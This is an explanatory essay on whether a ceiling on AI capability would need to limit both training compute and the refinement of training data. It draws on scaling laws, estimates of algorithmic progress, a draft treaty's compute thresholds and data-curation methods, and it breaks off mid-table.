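# Would a ceiling on AI capability have to limit both compute and the refinement of training data?

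## The argument and the ideas it depends on

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that no AI system may exceed. Anyone who wants to impose one has to decide what to restrict, and one argument about that choice starts from the sources of recent progress. AI models have improved because developers spend more computing power on them, and because developers train them on better data, much of which earlier models have filtered, rewritten or generated. If a ceiling restricted only computing power, better data could still carry models past it. If it restricted only the data, more computing power could do the same. In steps:

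1. Recent gains in AI capability come mainly from two inputs: compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model) and refined training data.
2. Either input can raise capability while the other stays fixed.
3. No other input matters enough to break a ceiling.
4. Therefore a ceiling on capability must limit both compute and the refinement of training data.

The idea of a ceiling drew new attention in October 2026. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, a column for the newsletter Platformer, Newton (2026) reported from The Curve, an annual Berkeley conference of laboratory executives, officials and non-profit leaders, where several speakers said that it may be desirable to limit how intelligent a future system can become. The speakers offered few details, and the conference's rules kept Newton from naming them. Newton suggested that a limit could restrict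 the use of leading models for AI research, cap the compute available to a system or the number of copies of itself it may run, or bar the deployment of models above a certain capability. None of these would limit training data as such. Newton added that nobody yet has the means to enforce a cap, and that the US government actively opposed one.

No published text appears to set out all four steps. The nearest is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), attributes AI development to the large-scale use of specialised chips and to better algorithms, and would therefore restrict both the scale of training and research into algorithms. Like the argument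 here, it limits two inputs, but the second is algorithms rather than the refinement of training data. It also notes that better algorithms and data make models more capable at a given scale of training, which is half of step 2. *The Closing Window* (2026) also pairs a compute threshold with limits on research, but it builds on the treaty and so adds no independent support.

The emphasis on data comes from a different source. An informal essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, relays the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that better data, more than better algorithms, explains most of the recent gains in training efficiency. The essay's own conclusion is more cautious. It accepts that data quality played an important role but notes that the numbers may not fully support his claim. None of these writers asserts step 3, and a treaty that restricts algorithm research in general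 is hard to reconcile with that step.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what follows a stretch of text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They collect raw data, much of it from the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. Next they pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little training in how to be a useful assistant.

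Developers measure how well pretraining went by the model's average error on text it has not seen, the pretraining loss. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives the formula. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t | all tokens before t)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, and a token at 1/8 adds three. A text made of those two tokens would have a loss of 2 bits per token, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. That number of options, four, is the perplexity, so the loss also goes by the name log-perplexity. Lower is better. The same quantity is the smallest average number of bits per token in which anyone could store the text with the model's help, and for this reason Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity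 and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as the training of a compressor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that this process yields.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more compute each time they run. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used when models are run.

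Pretraining loss measures none of this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. To see what a finished model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Since models outgrow individual benchmarks, Epoch AI merges many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

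The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP at which their treaty would prohibit training.

FLOP counts alone do not say how capable a model will be, because methods and data improve. Researchers express such an improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given performance. Physical compute times the accumulated multipliers gives effective compute:

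effective compute = physical compute × compute multiplier

If better data lets developers reach the same score with a third of the computation, its multiplier is 3, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what previously took 3 × 10²⁴. Step 2 of the argument is in effect the claim that either factor on the right can grow while the other stays fixed. The Epoch AI essay gives a reason to doubt that the factors are so separate. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their multiplier grows with the size of the training run, so a cap on physical compute would also limit those multipliers.

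### Two readings of data refinement

Data refinement means using models to select, clean, rewrite or generate training data for later models. The argument changes a good deal depending on how much the term covers.

On a narrow reading, refinement of training data covers work on text before training starts, such as using a model to score web pages so developers can drop the poor ones, or to rewrite a muddled page clearly. A broad reading also includes what models produce during post-training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for example, the model writes many attempted solutions, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. In substance, this is generating and selecting training data, even though nobody needs to assemble a dataset beforehand. The reasoning traces can then be used to train other models. DeepSeek fine-tuned further models on the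 outputs of R1, a case of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one). Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for one such round of fine-tuning.

Step 1 is doubtful on the narrow reading, because the gain from GPT-4o to o3 did not come from cleaner web text. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He interprets OpenAI's loss figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with pretraining improving again only afterwards. He notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. Still, if his interpretation is even roughly right, a limit on filtering and rewriting text would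 not have affected most of two years' progress at OpenAI. Step 3 fails along with step 1, unless the limit on compute also restrains reinforcement learning.

On the broad reading, both steps look much stronger. Existing usage gives this reading some support, since the Epoch AI essay counts reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, among the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data. But the broad reading also makes the conclusion far more demanding, because a limit on refinement would affect most of post-training. Kaplan points out that models also learn to be honest and harmless during the reinforcement learning stage, so regulators could not simply stop it.

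"Refinement" should not cover every improvement in method, because step 3 would then be true by definition and uninformative about ceilings. The move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer changed the architecture but not the data, so on any sensible reading it isn't refinement. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, which leaves room for learning methods that make refined data less important. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) attribute the larger part of the efficiency gains in their small-scale experiments to data, but a substantial part to model design.

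Distillation raises a different difficulty, this time for step 2. According to the Epoch AI essay, copying a stronger model cuts the compute needed to reach an ability that already exists, but gives no access to abilities beyond those of the strongest model trained so far. Distillation therefore doesn't directly threaten a ceiling set well above today's best systems, but it could undo a ceiling at or below the present level by letting many more developers reach it with less compute.

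### Ceilings, slowdowns and the word "must"

Many current proposals aim to slow AI progress without setting a final level of capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a "speed limit" on AI systems that research and train their successors, and Newton treats this remark as a clue to what limits on intelligence might mean. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift compute away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that might follow once AI does AI research, by a year. That delay would meet the goal of a slowdown even if every other input kept improving.

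A ceiling has to keep models below the forbidden level indefinitely, which is harder than slowing their progress. Suppose that a cap on physical compute leaves the best models a factor of 100 in effective compute below that level, and that multipliers keep growing tenfold a year, the Epoch AI essay's best guess for recent software progress. The models would reach the forbidden level in two years. The essay's 80% range for that growth is 2 to 50 times a year, which would put the date anywhere from about fourteen months to nearly seven years away. In every case, the cap on compute only delays the models. The calculation assumes that multipliers keep growing at the old rate under the cap, and scale-dependent improvements make that doubtful. If the gains available at fixed compute ran out before they reached a factor of 100, the cap on compute would be a real ceiling on its own.

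An overhang is progress that developers make under a limit but cannot yet use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that an overhang could allow very quick catch-up growth if the limit ends or a company breaks it. The overhang would not matter if the ceiling lasted and nobody broke it or stole the unused methods.

The conclusion that a ceiling "must" limit both inputs means that both limits are necessary, not that they are sufficient. Necessity depends on a stronger version of step 2, in which holding down one input still lets the other raise capability past the ceiling, not just somewhat. It doesn't depend on step 3, because if better algorithms could also break the ceiling, a regime would need a third limit in addition to the first two. Step 3 would support the claim that limits on compute and refinement are sufficient.

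So a critic who points to some neglected source of progress refutes only the claim that two limits are enough. To show that one of them is unnecessary, the critic would have to argue that gains from the unrestricted input run out below the ceiling, or that one limit already restrains both inputs. The second possibility is serious because generating and checking data uses compute, so a compute limit that counted those operations would restrain part of refinement. A regulator might also limit a measured result instead of the inputs, as Pachocki suggests with common limits based partly on perplexity.

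Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically enough to forestall superintelligence if states implemented it today, though they add that advances in AI could weaken it. But the treaty also includes chip tracking, inspections and a ban on algorithmic research that reaches well beyond data, so their claim doesn't show that limits on compute and refinement alone would be enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a simpler measure, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a critical threshold, on the ground that total training compute is a key determinant of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, pretraining took 90 to 99% of all training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, and pretraining compute was a reasonable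 proxy for what a model could do. Distillation, synthetic data (training data that a model has written) and reasoning post-training have since made it a less reliable proxy, though it remains a primary driver of capability.

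## What compute contributes, and what a limit on compute alone leaves open

A cap on compute stops one of the two factors in effective compute from growing. Its effect depends on how much capability extra compute adds and how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers have measured both, but they are more confident about the first.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their pretraining losses:

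L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, or parameters, in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text.

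The compute for a run follows from the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

For a fixed C, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as compute grows, developers should increase model size and training tokens in equal proportion, and that existing models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla used the same compute as an older model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and trained on over four times the tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. A cap on compute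 would have allowed this improvement, and so would a limit on data refinement, since Chinchilla trained on more text from the same collection, in a slightly different mix.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found errors in the constants and re-estimated them from 240 of the original runs. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with the loss in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a developer splits each budget between N and D in the best way, these constants imply the following:

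| Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Loss above the floor E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 0.324 | 2.141 |
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 |

Compute has diminishing returns. Each hundredfold increase removes about 56% of the loss that remains above the floor, so the first such step in the table lowers the loss by 0.18 and the next, which uses a hundred times as much compute, lowers it by only 0.08. The last row is the least certain because it lies far beyond the runs used to fit the constants, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as it is extrapolated to larger runs.

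The formula does not measure data quality. D counts tokens, so a token of spam counts as much as a token from a textbook. The constants describe one collection of text and one way of building models, and both can change. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the data were good. The table therefore shows the effect of compute when data quality and methods stay the same, and a developer under a compute cap would have a strong reason to improve both.

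### What compute has bought so far

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and, on that trend, would grow roughly another 3,000-fold by 2030. A cap would end this growth, and there is good evidence that the loss in capability would be large. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, depend on training compute, release date and developer. They estimated that ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Among the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across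 the field were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

In the same data, though, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell. The first model from a major developer to reach 15% (after a correction for guessing) took about 10^23.1 FLOP, and by the end of the period another needed only about 10^21.4, a fiftyfold reduction. So developers set new records mostly by using more compute, while better methods reduced the compute needed to match old ones. A cap on compute would have prevented most of the new records but left the fiftyfold reduction largely unaffected. This evidence is limited because Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6ND, which leaves out reinforcement learning, and their data end just as reasoning models were spreading.

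### Effective compute and the time to catch up

The most widely used estimate of the compute multiplier comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They start from the scaling law and assume that better methods act as if the model and its dataset were larger than they are:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the current year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods make better use of weights and of data. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which equals physical compute times e^((a + b)(Y − Y₀)). The two rates add up, so a single multiplier covers both better data and better model design. From models published between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence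 interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, which most later writers round to three.

The length of the delay under a cap follows directly. Suppose that the cap leaves developers a factor g short of the compute behind some existing capability, and that methods improve by a factor m each year. After t years a capped run is worth m^t times its physical compute. It matches the target when m^t = g, so

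t = ln(g) / ln(m)

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today in about 4.2 years. This is ln(100)/ln(3), where 100 is the ratio between the two amounts of compute. The delay grows only with the logarithm of that ratio, so a much stricter cap adds little. Lowering the cap tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, would add only about 2.1 years.

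The result depends heavily on m, and threefold is at the low end of current estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer figure of about sixfold, which would close the gap in 2.6 years. (It also gives a total growth in effective compute of tenfold a year, but that includes cheaper hardware and higher spending, neither of which could enlarge a run already at the cap.) Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, reported much higher numbers in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). He grouped recent models by their average score on ten benchmarks and tracked the least training compute that any model had used to reach each score. The median yearly reduction was 16-fold, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expects 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

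There is some reason to doubt those figures. The yearly reduction ranged from twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another, and readers of the post objected that a method whose results vary this much can't be reliable. They added that newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks. Still, a direct comparison supports a yearly reduction well above threefold. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, trained it with about a tenth of the compute, and got a better model. The newer model has the advantage of being a reasoning model, but the two scored about the same even before post-training.

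Scher also says that these rates describe catching up with models that already exist, which distillation can speed up. A catch-up rate is right for the worked example, since the target is something that 10²⁶ FLOP already achieves. But once capped models had matched the best model from before the cap, there would be no stronger model to learn from, and the same pace might not continue.

A cap might also lower m directly, apart from any effect on researchers' experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a decade's improvements in model design together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 8 at the scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the essay behind the tenfold estimate, reports that extending the same curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the larger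 number is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If it is even roughly right, developers gained much of their efficiency by using a few existing ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap would end those gains.

In the usual model, capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which improving A helps only while A is smaller than T. With T fixed, capability stalls at T², so a cap on compute would then be a true ceiling. But the appendix also gives a reason for doubt. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were building large runs. Under a lasting cap, they might look for methods that suit small ones, as academic laboratories already do.

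### The thresholds in the draft treaty

In the treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and colleagues propose a cap that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, followed by monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate rule, aimed at models that predate the treaty, would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Many of those models have weights that anyone can download. Nobody can recall those copies, but the treaty could prevent large modifications to them.

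The drafters count between 50 and 100 models trained above the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They set the threshold that low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They would have preferred to limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and compute is at least easy to define and count. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Elsewhere they call the threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available before the treaty takes effect.

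The odds of that gamble change as algorithms improve. The drafters judged the threshold against the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2026 would be equivalent to one of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP using mid-2025 algorithms. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it would be equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### A cap that falls each year

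A limit on compute alone could, in principle, hold a ceiling on capability if regulators lowered the cap as methods improved. If they reduced it by exactly the factor m each year, effective compute would stay constant without any restrictions on training data or research. The "must" in the argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. The treaty provides for such changes. Its technical body could test new models to update the thresholds, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, and its director could make emergency changes that last thirty days without further approval.

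The difficulty is that a falling cap would soon affect ordinary hardware. If the cap has to fall threefold a year, it will drop 81-fold in four years, from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to the current monitoring threshold. To keep the same margin, that threshold would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, a single H100 would reach the new threshold in about a day and a half. MIRI estimates that most consumer PC hardware has between a tenth and a third of an H100's performance, so a home computer would take between four days and two weeks.

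Faster progress brings that point closer:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Years to close a hundredfold gap | Where a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP must stand after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 6× | cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 2.6 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 20× | Scher's 2025 analysis | 1.5 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem. They point out that the chip clusters to be monitored would shrink at the same rate as the cap, until consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. *The Closing Window* likewise says that governance through compute would likely end once a single consumer graphics chip would suffice.

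Regulators would also have to know m, which the table shows is poorly known. If they cut the cap to a third of its level each year while methods improved tenfold a year, effective compute would still grow more than 120-fold in four years. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone raised effective compute about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and regulators can't anticipate an invention like that when they set a schedule. A falling cap also applies only to new training. A developer may need 10,000 or more chips to train a leading model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few.

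A falling cap would work better if methods lose some of their advantage in smaller runs. Each reduction would then also lower the multiplier, so regulators could reduce the cap more slowly than the table suggests. That might add years, but the problem would remain unless the gains at small scale ran out altogether. The drafters chose to restrict research as well as compute, which would slow the improvement of methods and bring m closer to 1, the value at which the cap could stay where it is. *The Closing Window* argues that some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months.

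### Whether diminishing returns let small models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on small budgets will approach the best models in capability, because returns to compute diminish. They expect this to happen even if no developer is capped.

Their calculation compares a leading developer with a "meek" one who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with that budget, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, and both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader also increases spending about 3.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues put both into a scaling law in which the loss depends on compute alone:

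L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The leader pulls ahead at first. With these values, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years, then narrows because extra compute lowers the leader's loss less and less while the meek developer is still on the steep part of the curve. After ten years the leader spends over 300,000 times as much per run, but its loss is only 0.09 lower. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057 the gap peaks only after about ten years.

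A cap on large runs would hardly affect the meek developer. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, it would be about 27 years before $1,000 could buy 10²⁴ FLOP, and in the meantime better algorithms would get more capability from each operation. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to keep frontier capabilities from becoming widely available. They suggest that regulators may need new targets, possibly including data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. This is close to concluding that a ceiling must limit more than compute, but they are concerned with how widely capabilities spread and don't propose a ceiling.

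The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best cheap-to-run models were rapidly catching up with the best models overall, but the gap looked constant or even growing when they grouped models by size, a rough proxy for training compute. Using loss as the measure is also a problem, because a small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. For instance, only a few tokens in a large body of text depend on knowing arithmetic, so a model that has learned it will predict those tokens much better but have only a slightly lower average loss. Even a slight advantage may decide who wins in competitive settings.

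Gundlach and colleagues' most important reservation is that their model may not apply to systems trained on adaptively chosen data or on data the systems wrote themselves. The model assumes that all developers train their systems to predict the same fixed body of human text, so the gap closes as they approach the same floor on prediction error. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a system learns from, so there may be no common floor. A leader could use its extra compute to produce better training data and stay ahead, or a small developer could train on the leader's outputs and catch up sooner than the model predicts.

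## How models refine the data that trains their successors

Refined data could keep a leading developer ahead or help a small one catch up, depending on how developers produce it. Some methods transfer a stronger model's existing abilities to another model. Others use a model, which may be quite weak, to improve text that people wrote. Still others train a model on its own correct answers.

### Filtering and rephrasing web text

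Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies much of the text for pretraining, and much of that text is poor. Developers used to clean it mainly with hand-written rules, such as dropping pages on which few lines end in punctuation. They now also train classifiers to judge the content. Researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those scores and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens in their collection. Pages that scored at least 3 came to 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the collection.

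The researchers tested the result by training models of the same size on 350 billion tokens from each collection. The filtered text raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. But the classifier favoured pages on education and history over pages on business and entertainment, and the model trained on the larger collection was still better at predicting ordinary web text, such as Reddit posts.

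Rephrasing tries to keep the useful content that filtering discards along with the rejected pages. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite web passages of up to 300 tokens in one of four styles: very simple language, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult language, or questions and answers. They trained new models on equal parts of original and rewritten text, keeping the originals so that the models would still cope with typos and bad grammar. Pretraining needed about a third of the usual compute to reach the same performance.

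Nvidia researchers combined the two methods on a much larger scale. In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Su, Kong and colleagues describe a pipeline whose steps are easiest to see with a single document. Suppose a dental practice has a web page about flossing, surrounded by menus and appointment offers. Software extracts the English text and removes near-copies of it found elsewhere. Three classifiers rank the page against all the others and score it from 0 to 19, where 19 means the top 5%. The page keeps the highest of its three scores, because classifiers disagree a great deal about what is good. (When Su and colleagues compared two of them, only 10% of the pages that either rated highly had a high rating from both.)

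If the best score is 6 or lower, a 12-billion-weight model rewrites the page in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. If the best score is 19, the model writes several new versions, including a condensed passage, a list of facts and a set of questions with answers. One question it produced was "Is flossing important even if you brush your teeth twice a day?" The researchers left pages with scores in between unchanged because they lacked the time and resources to rewrite them. A last step strips stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version" from the model's output and discards fragments. The finished dataset has 4.4 trillion original tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones.

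A model with 8 billion weights scored 59.0 on MMLU when trained on the highest-quality part of this dataset, and 53.4 when trained on DCLM, an earlier filtered collection. Rewriting the low-quality pages contributed less. It raised the average over ten tests by 1.5 points but lowered the MMLU score by about one point. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting introduced errors, but they did not check whether the new text was accurate.

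The largest reported gain comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Its paper *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-weight model needed 23 billion tokens of the company's mix to match the results of 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open web collection. That is a 7.7-fold reduction, but RedPajama has had very little curation. The reduction was 2.7-fold when compared with Nvidia's synthetic text.

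Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared the rival methods on the same twelve benchmarks and found that most did worse than filtering alone. DCLM, the filtered dataset, averaged 13.8. Of eight established ways to rephrase text, only question-and-answer pairs beat it, with 14.6. The researchers' own best format, which turns a page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, reached 15.3. Rephrasing can therefore add to good filtering, depending on the format.

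### Rewriting data that developers could not otherwise use

Emails, private messages and company documents contain far more text than the public web, but a model trained on them might repeat somebody's phone number. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose having a model rewrite each item to meet a requirement, such as containing no private facts, while changing as little else as possible. They tested this on over 20,000 sentences covering 108 kinds of personal information. They gave Gemini Pro 1.5 one general instruction and compared it with a commercial service that uses a separate detector for each kind. Gemini removed 99% of the private strings, while the service found 53%. Gemini also made fewer false alarms, since 80% of what it changed was private, compared with 52% for the service.

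The rewritten data remained useful for training. In an experiment with invented companies, a model trained on the raw records answered 32% of questions about public facts and 26% of questions about private ones. A model trained on the rewritten records answered 25% of the public questions and none of the private ones. A model trained on the commercial service's version could answer neither kind, because the service had deleted nearly every name.

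Anonymising private records increases the supply of training data as well as improving its quality. A rule that stopped developers from rewriting web pages but let them anonymise private records would therefore leave them a large source of new training text.

### Distillation and checked solutions

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into several smaller Qwen models, its students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

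| Model | Weights in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student does well on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, but scores on the two harder tests fall quickly as the students get smaller. No student matches its teacher on any of the tests.

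Checked solutions work differently, because the selection adds something that the model did not have. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. If it tries one such problem 50 times, the chance of at least one correct solution is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A model attempts each problem several times, and a program that can recognise the correct answer keeps the correct attempts and discards the others. Developers then train the next model, or the same one, on solutions that the original model rarely found, and the success rate rises. Problems that the model never solves add nothing to the training data.

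Mathematics and programming suit this method because checking an answer in these fields is much easier than finding one. In *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a Berkeley lecture, the Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) describes a model translating a short Python program into C++. Running the new program shows whether the translation works. The clearest measurement of what such training adds is the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though training on problems with checkable answers does not account for the whole gap.

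### The staircase

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described refinement as a staircase, in which each model helps to prepare the training data for the next until developers have a "perfect training set". He argued that models had grown so large because developers in effect ask them to memorise the internet, where examples of good thinking are mixed with facts. In his view, a large model is needed to help separate the two and recast the data in a better form. A model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, could then be trained to be very capable by the standards of 2024, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry. Su and colleagues described the same idea as a "learned flywheel", in which better data produces better models, which in turn improve the data.

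Developers now use models to prepare training data for later ones. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5, Grok and Kimi K2 among the models whose makers report using rephrased text or gaining from it. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta applied the practice during pretraining. As the new model reads each document, a finished model rewrites the next passage and judges the new model's attempts to continue the text, and training rewards the better continuations. Factuality improved by 36% and safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary pretraining. But the new model had 1.4 billion weights, while the models assisting it had 8 billion and 120 billion, so the gains brought it to a level that other models had already reached.

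For the staircase to keep rising, a better model has to produce better data. Niklaus and colleagues tested this directly. They had models of five sizes turn the same web pages into mathematics problems, and trained models of four sizes on the results:

| Size of the model in training | Rephraser: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
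| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

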